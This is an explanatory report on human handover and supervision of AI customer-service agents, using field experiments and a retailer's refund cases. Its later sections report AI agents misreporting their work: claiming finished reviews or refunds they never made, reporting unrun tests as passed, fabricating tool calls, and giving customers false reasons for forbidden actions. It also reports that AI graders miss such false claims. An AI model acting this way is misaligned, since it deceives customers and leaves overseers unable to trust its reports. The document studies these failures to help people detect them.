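When the researchers analyzed the data by hour instead of by day, they found that repeat contacts on standard chats rose by 2.5 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This rise is small compared with the roughly 43% of all chats in the study that led to another contact, but the agent may have solved slightly fewer problems than people did. The drop in ratings was much larger, but customers rated only 17% of chats.

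Workers who supervised the agent did a little better on their other chats, apparently because they paid more attention to them. They switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other work during each one. These chats were 94% of the total, so the small gain offset the large loss on standard chats. The retailer can't expect the same, because its agent answers every contact first, which would leave few chats to benefit.

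### Results by type of escalation

The researchers sorted the agent's chats by how they ended and matched each with a similar chat that a person had handled from the start. Monitoring software triggered a technical escalation when the customer's problem had gone beyond what the agent could do, and an emotional escalation when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors could also take over on their own initiative.

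| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

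The lengths in the table differ from the percentages in the study because the researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale. Their figure for chats without an escalation is −0.646, which they describe as a 64.6% fall. Those chats were e^−0.646, or 0.52, times as long, a fall of 48%. Where chats were longer, the correction raises the percentage, so 0.408 means an increase of 50%.

When the AI agent failed for technical reasons, people recovered the chat but took some extra time. They did much worse with frustrated customers, but those chats explain only a small part of the fall in ratings. If each type's loss is weighted by how common it was, the average loss is about 0.45 points. Of that, 0.30 comes from chats that nobody took over, which better handovers can't improve. Customers in those chats came back no more often than customers who dealt with a person, so Wang and colleagues suspect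 that they disliked how the agent communicated. The agent dates from May 2024, and a newer model may do better.

### Does it help to step in earlier?

Wang and colleagues conclude that timing matters most. The software flagged frustration late in the chat, after customers' messages had turned negative. Technical escalations and supervisors' own takeovers came much earlier.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign chats to an early or a late takeover. They matched chats on twelve features, such as the type of problem, the mood of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance. Most of these were fixed before the conversation developed. The emotional escalations are by definition chats that then went badly, while their matches include chats that went well. A customer who is refused a refund may be just as angry when a person refuses it, so the comparison probably overstates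 the harm the agent did.

Selection affects the other rows too. Chats without an escalation went smoothly enough that nobody stepped in, so the 48% time saving probably comes partly from easy cases, and the true loss in ratings may be larger. Supervisors may also have taken over the chats they thought they could rescue.

The rating losses were 0.928 points after emotional escalations and 0.524 after supervisors' takeovers. The 0.40-point difference is inconclusive because few of these customers left a rating, which makes the margin of error about 0.50. The difference in repeat contacts is clearer, at 9.2 points with a margin of about 5.5. Early intervention is therefore a plausible explanation for these differences and is easy to try, but the experiment doesn't prove that it caused them.

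The retailer could test whether offering a person early makes customers less likely to come back within a week. Whenever its software first detects mild frustration, it could randomly either offer a person at once or let the agent continue. Any customer who asked for a person would still get one. Suppose 36% of frustrated customers now come back within a week and an early offer would cut this to 30%. The retailer would need about 960 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take nearly five months at 400 frustrated customers a month.

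### Why workers did less for frustrated customers

After an emotional escalation, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. They took the initiative, such as by explaining or following up unasked, in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered somewhat weaker solutions, based on a language model's ratings, which closely matched those of human checkers. They showed about as much empathy as in other chats.

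The researchers also report that workers contributed only 43% of the exchanges in these chats, compared with 65% after technical escalations. This share is a poor measure of effort because it shrinks the later a worker joins. Dividing the averages suggests that the agent had gone through about seven exchanges before an emotional escalation, but only three before a technical one.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in effort to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying when they believe their actions make no difference. A worker who joins a chat late and finds an angry customer may decide the chat can't be saved. The researchers didn't ask the workers what they thought, so other explanations remain possible. The agent may already have asked most of the useful questions, or the worker may have had nothing better to offer than the agent did.

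Pay may have contributed. For non-standard chats, Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay by a bonus for service quality, but it paid for standard chats only by the number handled. The same rules applied after every type of escalation, so pay can't explain the difference by itself, but paying by number gave workers little reason to persist with a customer who was hard to please. The retailer can avoid this by judging its supervisors on whether the customer's problem was solved, and by letting them offer more than the agent can.

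### Specialists or mixed roles

A company can have some employees only watch the agent and take over its chats, or it can have everyone do this while also serving their own customers. Specialists might notice frustration sooner and step in more readily because they have no customers of their own to distract them. But they would gradually lose touch with customers' problems and spend their days with people the agent had already disappointed. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the experiment's researchers, asks "who wants that?" and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone who takes the job.

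Mixed roles keep people's skills fresh and spread the difficult customers around. They also produced the gain on Taobao's other chats. But a supervisor who is busy with a customer may notice trouble late.

The Taobao experiment can't settle the choice, because it compared mixed roles with having no agent at all. Other evidence on how such work affects people is indirect. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied a meal-delivery company that introduced AI help for its human staff. Mood improved among employees who worked only in chat but worsened among those who also covered other channels. The researchers think the second group came to judge their other work by the standard of the assisted chats. A supervisor who moves between watching an agent and answering phones unaided might feel the same way.

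The retailer's choice depends on how many staff it has. Its 2,400 monthly escalations take about 12 minutes each, or 480 hours in total, and checking the agent's work takes another 120. The four supervisors work 600 hours a month between them, so if the service is open for 300 hours, two are on duty at a time. Escalations alone require 96 minutes of work per open hour, so if one supervisor only watched the agent, the other could not keep up.

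The supervisors also can't watch everything between cases. If the agent's contacts last as long as the average Taobao chat, about eight or nine are in progress at any moment. The retailer should therefore choose mixed roles, rely on software for early alerts, and share out the frustrated customers. At 400 a month, those customers would take at least 80 hours, more than half of one person's working month.

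A larger company could rotate people through short shifts of only watching the agent and have them serve ordinary customers for the rest of the day. This might let them intervene early and keep their skills fresh, but the Taobao experiment didn't test it.

### Making the transfer

Contact centers distinguish cold transfers, which just put the customer in the next queue, from warm transfers, in which whoever was helping the customer stays to introduce the next person and explain the problem. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a study of how companies combine chatbots and people, reports a survey in which customers preferred warm transfers even when they had to wait longer. Survey answers don't always predict behavior, but an AI agent can provide the introduction at almost no expense.

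| Step | In chat | By phone |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The agent writes that a person will take over, why, and how long the wait is | The agent says the same and offers a callback |
| Waiting | The customer sees her place in the queue and can add details | The customer hears an updated estimate and can switch to a callback |
| First words | The representative gives her name and states the problem in one sentence | The agent introduces the representative, who then states the problem |
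| Identity | The software passes on the customer's sign-in | The software passes on the result of the code check |
| Facts | The representative asks whether anything is wrong or missing | The same |

The announcement should give a reason. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), which proposes a design for agents that predict their own failures, advises telling the customer that a handover is happening and why. For the lamp, the agent could write, "I can't see the damage clearly in your photo, so I'm asking a colleague to look at it. The wait is about six minutes." The customer then knows that nobody has refused her refund.

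Customers also need to notice when a person takes over. *From Metrics to Meaning* (2026) describes a field experiment with a robot at the entrance of a shop. More passersby stopped, but a smaller share of them went on to be served by a clerk, and many encounters ended at the robot. The study recommends a short announcement, such as telling the shopper that a clerk will now help. Shoppers with no particular need differ from customers who want a refund, but a change of speaker is even harder to see in a chat window.

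A Taobao chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce shows a handover to a person without an announcement. A customer had paid 653 yuan and got only 598 back. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker then took over, but her first message only asked the customer to wait a moment, in much the same style as the agent's. She asked the customer to confirm the order number, found a service fee that the refund had left out, and paid the rest. The customer thanked her, but at first had no way of knowing that someone new was looking at the problem.

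The retailer's representative could start with, "Hi, I'm Dana. Your lamp arrived broken and you'd like the $60 back. Have I got that right?" This saves the customer from telling the story again and lets her correct any errors in the escalation summary, the agent's account of the case that Dana is relying on.

A representative can greet a chat customer immediately and then spend a few minutes reading the case, but on the phone, silence sounds like a lost connection. The representative should therefore read the case before joining a call, while the AI agent stays on the line and tells the caller what is happening.

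Asking customers to prove their identity again makes them feel that they are starting over. The sample messages in *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* show that staff at the meal-delivery company often began chats by asking for a phone number. At the retailer, the software should show the representative how and when the customer verified her identity. A new check makes sense only if she asks for something riskier, such as an address change after a refund, or if the connection has dropped.

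In a callback, it is the customer who has to decide whether to trust the caller, since a fraudster can also call and claim to be from the retailer. When the customer accepts a callback, the agent can show a short number in her account, which the representative reads out at the start of the call. The representative should never ask her to read out a sign-in code.

### How long customers wait

*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), a set of experiments on why people choose or avoid chatbots, advises companies to give customers faster access to a person after a chatbot has failed them. The retailer can estimate what that would take. When two people share one queue, a standard formula gives the average wait:

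W = s × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

Here s is the average time a case takes, and ρ is the share of the two people's time that cases fill. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that their lengths vary widely and that nobody gives up waiting. The retailer has eight escalations an hour, averaging 12 minutes each, so cases fill 96 of every 120 minutes and ρ is 0.8. The average wait is 12 × 0.64 / 0.36, or about 21 minutes.

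If the agent avoided its 600 unnecessary escalations a month, ρ would fall to 0.6 and the average wait to about 7 minutes. With the present number of escalations, a third person on duty would cut the average wait to just over 2 minutes. Spain requires companies to answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes, which is stricter than requiring a three-minute average. The retailer would need four people on duty to meet that standard across all escalations, unless it moved customers who ask for a person to the front of the queue.

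The agent can also try to answer a question while the customer waits for a person. *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents* (2022) proposes placing each question in the queue for a person as soon as it arrives, if there is a queue, so that the customer loses no time if the virtual agent can't answer it. If the agent does find the answer, she no longer needs her place.

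The customer with the blurred photo could join the queue and send a new photo while she waits. If three in four new photos settle the matter, as assumed earlier, most such customers would get their refund before a person was free. A customer who has asked for a person should keep her place in the queue whatever the agent finds, and the agent should stop trying to solve the problem if she tells it to.

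### When customers doubt that a person has answered

A quick reply from a person can backfire if the customer has just dealt with a failed chatbot. Zhang and Narayandas found this in a year-long experiment at a meal-delivery company with 138 employees and more than 250,000 conversations, as Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* recounts. The company gave its employees an AI tool that suggested replies, starting on randomly varied dates from January 2021. Employees with the tool answered 22% faster, and their customers' messages became more positive.

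After a chatbot failed, however, customers who got very fast replies suspected they were still talking to a bot, and their mood improved more when the employee took longer to answer. The researchers call this a spillover, because the chatbot's failure damages the conversation with the employee. The experiment varied who had the tool and when, not how long each reply took, so slow and fast replies may also have differed in other ways.

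Employees used the suggested replies less often, by 1.8 percentage points, when the chatbot had just misunderstood the customer. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* gives two possible explanations, which the data couldn't distinguish. Employees may have trusted the AI less after seeing the chatbot fail, or they may have avoided replies that would sound automated to an irritated customer.

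The appendices suggest slowing down the AI's suggestions in these cases, or telling the customer that a person is answering and that AI only helps with the wording. The retailer should tell the customer, because artificial delays add to the time she has already spent in a queue and don't show that a person is answering, since an AI agent can pause too. The chat software should mark the representative's messages with her name and the word "person", and never put that label on the AI agent's messages. The representative should also write her first message herself and mention something specific about the case.

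### Evidence from phone calls

Wang and colleagues summarize an earlier field experiment on voice AI in a call center, which found fewer complaints in some cases. But when the system failed to recognize what callers said, more of them needed a person and their results were worse. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since that experiment was published in 2023, although some systems can still have trouble with accents.

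The closest test of a later switch from AI to people comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment. AI callers persuaded far fewer of them to pay than human callers did. Switching to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much, but not all, of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late amount than those called only by people, and were more likely to miss later payments.

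A caller who wants a refund doesn't need persuading, so the retailer shouldn't expect the same loss. But the result fits the pattern on Taobao and at the meal-delivery company, where a poor start with a machine still affected the conversation after a person took over.

AI voice agents have done better at collecting information. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found in a field experiment on job interviews that applicants were 12% more likely to get an offer after an interview with an AI agent, and the companies' new employees were no less productive. The AI interviews were more consistent than human ones and drew out more information relevant to hiring. For the retailer's phone line, this is a reason to let the agent collect the order number, details of the damage and the customer's preferred remedy before a representative joins, unless the caller has asked to skip the questions.

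## How accurate the agent's own reports are

Dana's opening line to the customer with the broken lamp comes from the agent's escalation summary. The supervisors also rely on the agent's closing messages and case notes. The agent can get any of these reports wrong in three ways.

| Fault | What the agent writes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about the conversation | "The customer wants a replacement lamp." | She asked for her $60 back |
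| Omission | "The lamp arrived broken and the photo is blurred." | She also wrote that she had cut her hand on the glass |
| Overclaim | "I have refunded your $60." | The action log contains no refund |

An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. An agent that refunds $80 by mistake and accurately reports the refund has made an error, but it hasn't overclaimed. An agent that reports it couldn't issue a refund hasn't overclaimed either.

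If Dana repeats a false statement, the customer will probably correct her. An omission is harder to catch, because the customer doesn't see the summary and may assume that Dana knows about her hand. An overclaim makes a case look solved to anyone who reads only the chat.

### Checking summaries fact by fact

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the first two faults by splitting summaries into individual facts. Its test, OmniCSEval, covers 1,800 conversations, including 300 customer-service chats of about 200 words each.

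The researchers first listed the key facts that a good summary of each conversation should contain. A language model proposed the facts and then reviewed its own list, and human experts decided on the ones it had rejected. The service chats have about ten key facts each. Then 28 models summarized every conversation, with no further instructions. Finally, another model looked for each key fact in the summary, then split the summary into single facts and checked each one against the conversation.

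Completeness is the share of the conversation's key facts that the summary contains, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports. Suppose the lamp chat has ten key facts. The agent's summary includes nine of them and adds that the customer wants a replacement, which she never said. Completeness is 90% because one key fact is missing, and faithfulness is 90% because one of the summary's ten facts is unsupported.

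The table compares reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with models that answer directly, on the customer-service chats.

| Model | Reasoning | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 88.3% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Yes | 84.1% | 93.3% |
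| Qwen3-235B Instruct | No | 76.4% | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.6 Thinking | Yes | 76.1% | 94.8% |
| GLM-4.6 Instruct | No | 76.4% | 95.2% |

In three of the four pairs, the reasoning model left out less, but in none was it more faithful. Results were similar across all six kinds of conversation tested. A retailer that switches to a reasoning model can expect fewer omissions, but not necessarily fewer false statements. Newer models are now available, and a company can also tell its agent what a summary must include, which the researchers did not do.

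The 95.8% faithfulness figure applies to each fact, not to each summary. If a summary contains ten facts and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.958¹⁰, or 65%, so about one summary in three contains at least one unsupported fact. If errors instead cluster in difficult conversations, fewer summaries would be affected, but each would contain more errors. Whatever the pattern, between 4.2% and 42% of ten-fact summaries contain an error.

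Omissions are more common than unsupported facts. At 91.1% completeness, 61% of summaries with ten key facts would leave out at least one. Across the retailer's 2,400 escalations a month, about 1,450 summaries would omit a key fact and about 840 would include an unsupported fact.

Not every gap in a summary matters, and people disagree about which ones do. When the experts in the study judged the facts the model rejected, they agreed least on customer-service conversations. Their agreement was 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 over all conversations. A company that wants complete summaries has to decide for itself which facts its representatives need.

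The faithfulness scores are also less certain than their decimal places imply. The model that checked the facts agreed closely with people on whether a summary contained a key fact, but it scored 87% at judging whether the conversation supported a fact, where guessing would score 50%. If it wrongly rejected 4% of supported facts, a perfect summary would score 96%. The automated grader of the agent's work has the same weakness.

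### Reading motives into a conversation

Some statements in a summary can't be checked against any single message. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the example "The customer is annoyed about the slow delivery" into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery annoyed her. A summary can get the first three right and still be wrong about why the customer was annoyed.

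Researchers at Cresta, which sells AI for contact centers, had two annotators judge such claims. Without guidance, the annotators agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.28. Agreement rose to 0.58 when they followed a guide that split each claim into parts. It reached 0.82 only after the team removed 84 claims that reasonable people could judge either way. Of these, 31 were about feelings and 53 were about how things were connected, such as why a customer chose a plan.

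Excluding 84 ambiguous claims, 65 of the remaining 410 (16%) were false or unsupported. Including the ambiguous ones, 30% of all the claims were either wrong or impossible to settle. The team published invented conversations modeled on real ones, but it reports a similar share of unsupported claims among its customers. The best AI grader had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.86 out of 1 on the clear cases only.

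A model may also give a reason for a call when the conversation contains none. In one of the team's examples, the recording contained only a voicemail greeting, but when asked what the customer had called about, the model answered that it was the management system. The retailer's phone line will produce similar recordings whenever a callback reaches a customer's voicemail.

Dana should therefore treat the agent's explanation of a customer's mood as a guess. The lamp customer may be angry about the glass, the second photo or the wait, and apologizing for the wrong one could make things worse.

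### Ten ways to distort a chat

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in conversation summaries into ten types. The examples below use a chat in which a customer reports a broken lamp, the agent asks for a photo, and the customer sends a blurred one and asks for a refund.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong order | "The agent asked for a photo after she demanded a refund." |
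| Missed turn | The summary leaves out the agent's request for a photo |
| Wrong speaker | "The agent offered a refund." |
| Assumed identity | "The elderly customer" |
| Statement reported as fact | "The lamp arrived broken," instead of "She says the lamp arrived broken" |
| Wrong link | The summary attaches the $60 price to another item in her order |
| Changed meaning | "The photo shows no damage." |
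| Invented statement | "She asked for express shipping." |
| Added explanation | "The courier probably dropped it." |
| Missed detail | The summary leaves out the color of the lamp |

The researchers had people mark these errors in 192 summaries that Llama 3.3, an older open model, wrote of chats with an AI assistant. About 70% of the summaries contained at least one false or invented element, and 30% skipped a whole turn. These results are much worse than OmniCSEval suggests, but the two aren't directly comparable because the summarizer was weaker and the marking stricter. Most missed turns came from the middle of the conversation, while invented statements and explanations tended to appear at the end of the summary.

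In 21% of the summaries, a speaker's statement appeared as fact. Ramnath and colleagues consider this harmless in casual chats but a problem when, for example, a bank's customer is talking to its staff. The retailer could pay a customer because a summary presented their unverified claim as fact. Similarly, if the agent wrongly told a customer that it had issued a refund, a summary based on the chat alone may record the refund as done in the case file.

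AI graders catch some of these errors better than others. Four graders scored between 61% and 68% at deciding whether a summary contained anything false or invented, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of them, GPT-5, scored 83% on missed turns but only 55% on changed meanings.

### Overclaims about work

An agent that overclaims misreports its own actions, which it can check in its own record, whereas a summarizer that misreads a chat misreports what somebody said. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how often coding agents overclaim. In their OverclaimBench test, an agent has to review 100 to 519 files, such as program code, mathematical proofs or planning documents, and write a one-page brief that explains how much it covered.

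The researchers measured coverage from the record of the agent's tool calls. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file. All the files fit within each model's context window, no tool was broken, and nobody asked the agents to hide anything. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least a line of every file | 366 | |
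| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

The reviews were incomplete in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the incomplete ones were misleading, either because they made a false claim or because they didn't mention what was missing. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about their gaps.

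The false claims hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read part of every file. Agents that admitted their gaps missed 77%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, because a grader that sees only the final report may score an agent that claims to have finished above one that admits a gap. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI has blamed similar behavior in its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and says it reduced the problem by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

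In the other large study, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the closing reports from 5,851 real coding sessions with the logs to get their figure of one reported action in eleven. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so most actions had to be left out. A model that tried to reconstruct the actions from the report alone scored 0.20 out of 1. Reports of sessions that developers later had to correct were almost as complete as the others, so a less complete report was not a sign that something had gone wrong.

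Some claims had no support in the logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none, and another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code when the log ended before that step. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done. An AI checker was little help. It found support in the logs for 66 of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36. The researchers chose the 99 claims to cover each kind of verdict, so the person's figure doesn't measure how accurate reports are in general.

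### What carries over to short contacts

Both studies are about coding agents, and their rates don't transfer to the retailer. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made their tasks long and tedious, and they warn against applying the rates to other kinds of work. The lamp contact takes perhaps four tool calls, to find the order, open the photo, read the policy and issue the refund. An agent can mention all four in two sentences, so the one-in-eleven figure is of little use for such a contact. It would be more relevant to longer contacts, such as the banking tasks in Sierra's test.

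The habit of reporting a result without taking the action that would produce it could carry over to customer service, because a false "done" is as easy to write in a short task as in a long one. False claims about reading could carry over too. If the agent writes that it has checked the returns policy, the order and refund records won't show whether that is true. Only the action log can show whether it opened the page.

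*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzes 9,876 simulated customer-service contacts from the 2025 version of Sierra's test, with agents from eight model families. Agents failed 895 of the 4,029 retail tasks. In 47% of those failures, the agent claimed success in its closing message, for example by saying that a return request had gone through. In 28%, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer over, and in the rest the closing message was unclear. About one in ten retail contacts ended with a false report of success.

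These tasks were harder than most of the retailer's contacts, so its agent would make fewer such claims. But if the same 47% applied to the 276 contacts it gets wrong each month, about 130 of them would look solved. The number of true overclaims is probably lower, because Advani counted every failed task with a closing message that claimed completion, which may include cases where the agent did what it said but should have done something else. People who checked 100 of the labels agreed with 92.

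The share of failures that ended with a claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen reasoning model, which often reasoned that the action must have worked instead of checking. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked, the share was only 3%. Advani suggests that an independent check may discourage false claims, but there were only 15 such cases and telecom differs from retail in other ways.

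AI graders that read the contacts were poor at finding the false claims. None of the five graders, under any of several sets of instructions, rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one more than 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Giving them a full description of what the agent should have done didn't help. They took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was finished. A much simpler program, which scores words and phrases, reached 83%. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of contacts, the simple program caught 72% of the false claims and the best AI grader caught 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it needed new examples before it worked well in a different industry.

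Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) report in *The Agent Knew* that customer-service agents in tests also gave customers false reasons for actions that the rules forbade, such as claiming that a booking was recent enough to change.

### What to take from the text and what from the log

The retailer can check the refund system's records to see whether the agent paid a refund, instead of guessing from the agent's wording. A language model can list the actions that each closing message claims, and ordinary code can look for each one in the action log. This check could cover all 20,000 contacts, and supervisors would need to review only the mismatches.

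| What the supervisor or representative wants to know | Where to look | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer wants | The agent's summary | Usually right, and the customer can correct it |
| What the customer reported, and what the agent promised her | The chat itself | Summaries leave things out, and a promise is not a tool call |
| Why she is upset | The chat, or the customer | Even people disagree about motives |
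| What the agent paid, changed or closed | The action log | The agent may report an action it never took |
| Which orders, photos and policies it opened | The action log | Claims about reading leave no other trace |
| What it left undone | The action log | Agents often leave gaps out of their reports |
| Whether the problem is solved | Company records and repeat contacts | A refund can go through and still be the wrong remedy |

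The agent's text is still a useful guide to the case. If Dana reads that the photo is blurred and the customer wants $60, she knows where to start. But she shouldn't tell the customer a refund is on its way until she has seen the refund in the log.

The log is reliable only if the agent can't edit it, because a record the agent can write to is no better than its own account. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation found clear signs of fake tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

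The log can't show how carefully the agent worked. In OverclaimBench, agents left a defect out of their reports 17% of the time even when they had every line needed to spot it in front of them. If the retailer's agent opened the photo of the lamp, the log proves only that it had the chance to see the damage. A person has to look at the same photo to tell whether the agent judged it correctly.

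## Writing the escalation summary

The retailer's software can copy part of each escalation summary straight from the action log, so the agent writes only the rest. A double charge shows why this matters. On Thursday 3 December, Elena Moreno writes that her bank's app shows two charges of $84 for one rug, and that she wants one of them back. The agent looks up the order and escalates, because it may refund only $65 on its own. It writes this summary for Dana:

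> We charged Ms. Moreno twice for her recent order. I confirmed the duplicate charge and explained the next steps to her. She was upset about the charge but friendly throughout. The $84 is above my limit, so I am passing the case to a colleague, who should refund it as soon as possible. I am confident that this will resolve the matter.

The summary reads well, but if Dana follows it, the retailer loses $84. The payment record shows one completed charge and one pending charge. A pending charge is money the bank has set aside but the retailer hasn't collected. The retailer won't collect it, because there is only one order, and the bank will release the money on 10 December. If Dana refunds $84 now, she refunds the completed charge, and a week later Ms. Moreno has the rug and all of her money.

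Dana also doesn't learn that Ms. Moreno's rent comes out of the same account at 9:00 on Friday, or that the agent has told Ms. Moreno she will have the $84 back today.

### The fields and the reasons for them

CX Network's trade article *The five-minute handoff* recommends sending the representative a short brief instead of the full transcript, since nobody can read a long conversation while the customer waits. The brief should give the customer's goal, the facts the agent has verified, the systems it has checked, the steps it has tried, the reason it stopped and the next safe action. The retailer's format includes all of these, plus a deadline and anything the agent promised.

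The first field gives the decision Dana has to make and her deadline. The decision should be written as a question with more than one answer, such as "Cancel the pending charge or refund $84?" The fluent summary has an instruction to refund the money instead, so she may not notice that she has a choice.

Putting a deadline first risks weakening a restriction that follows it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested how well a restriction survives when one AI agent hands work to another. The restriction survived in all 120 trials when it was passed on in its original form, but the survival rate fell to 66% when the message put a deadline before it. People may read more carefully than agents do, but a representative with a 9:00 deadline also has a reason to treat "must not" as "preferably not". If the policy forbids something in the case, the first field should therefore state the prohibition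 next to the deadline, in the policy's own words.

A customer's request can differ from her goal. Ms. Moreno asks for a refund, but she wants $84 in her account by Friday morning, and a refund can take days to reach a card.

The software fills in the actions taken, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done. It should also list the obvious action missing from the log. If Dana sees "No refund", she knows that issuing one won't pay the customer twice.

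The summary puts facts in three fields, depending on whether the agent found them in a company system, heard them from the customer or inferred them. CX Network gives the example of a customer who says her order never arrived while the carrier's record shows a delivery. A representative needs to see that conflict immediately. A single paragraph tends to hide such conflicts, as the agent's phrase "confirmed the duplicate charge" did.

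"Checked" should mean that a company system returned the fact during this contact, not that the agent seems to have been careful. Even people who read the full record can't reliably tell whether an agent verified its work. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators judged this for 40 randomly chosen agent logs and agreed only a little more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.29).

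The trigger field records which rule or signal caused the escalation. Results on Taobao differed sharply by type of escalation, and Dana would start differently in each case. If the refund tool failed twice, for example, she shouldn't try it a third time. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and agents share, proposes that the record distinguish an agent's decision not to decide from a timeout, a failure or silence. The software has this information, so it should fill in this field too.

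The summary should quote the exact words of any promise the agent made. The Air Canada case showed that a company may have to pay for what its chatbot tells a customer, and someone who reads only "explained the next steps" can't tell whether the agent promised anything.

### Options and a recommendation, last

The agent's recommendation comes at the end so that Dana judges the facts before reading it. In *First Impressions* (2026), people rated products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary. The AI summary swayed them more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position.

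Experts also move toward a suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists shifted their estimates about halfway to the AI's figure on average, and further when they were short of time, as representatives usually are. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people test a hypothesis. Accuracy was similar, but people who received recommendations required less evidence to accept a conclusion. A company that tracked only accuracy would not notice this.

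Forming a view first seems to protect people from over-relying on the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer in 82% of cases when they were least sure of their own, and in 36% when they were most sure. But confident people would also resist good advice, and those who felt sure may have been better at the task.

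None of these experiments involved customer service, and order matters less in a summary short enough to take in at a glance, because Dana can skip straight to the bottom. For closures and large refunds, the software could hide the recommendation until she has chosen an option, as it does in the test of the confidence threshold. To find out whether hiding it matters, the retailer could leave the recommendation out of one summary in ten. If representatives choose the agent's preferred option in 90% of cases when they see the recommendation and 75% when they don't, it is changing about 15 decisions in 100, and the supervisors can check whether the changes are improvements.

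### The same case, rewritten

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Cancel the pending $84 charge, or refund $84? Decide before Friday 9:00. |
| Customer wants | $84 back before her rent is due (10:02) |
| Actions taken | Opened order 48213 and its payments. No refund or cancellation. (log, lines 1 and 2) |
| Checked | One order for $84. Two $84 charges on 3 December: one completed, one pending until 10 December. (log, line 2) |
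| Customer says | Her bank app shows both charges. Her rent leaves the account on Friday at 9:00. (10:02, 10:04) |
| Agent infers | She may have pressed "Pay" twice. |
| Trigger | Refund above the agent's $65 limit |
| Promised | The agent told her she would "have the $84 back today". (10:09) |
| Options | Cancel the pending charge, refund the completed one, or wait until 10 December |
| Recommendation | Cancel the pending charge. Right in 27 of 30 earlier double-charge cases. |

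The new version is about 120 words, somewhat longer than the old one, but Dana can act on all of it. It gives the order number and the amounts instead of "a billing issue with her recent order". It replaces the "duplicate charge" with two charges that have different statuses, and this difference decides the case. It also quotes the promise, so Dana knows she has to correct it if the bank can't release the money today.

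The agent's remarks that Ms. Moreno was upset and friendly are gone because neither would change what Dana does. The theory that she pressed "Pay" twice stays, but as an inference, because a fault in the retailer's checkout would look the same from her side. The last line gives a count of past results instead of the agent's claim to be confident.

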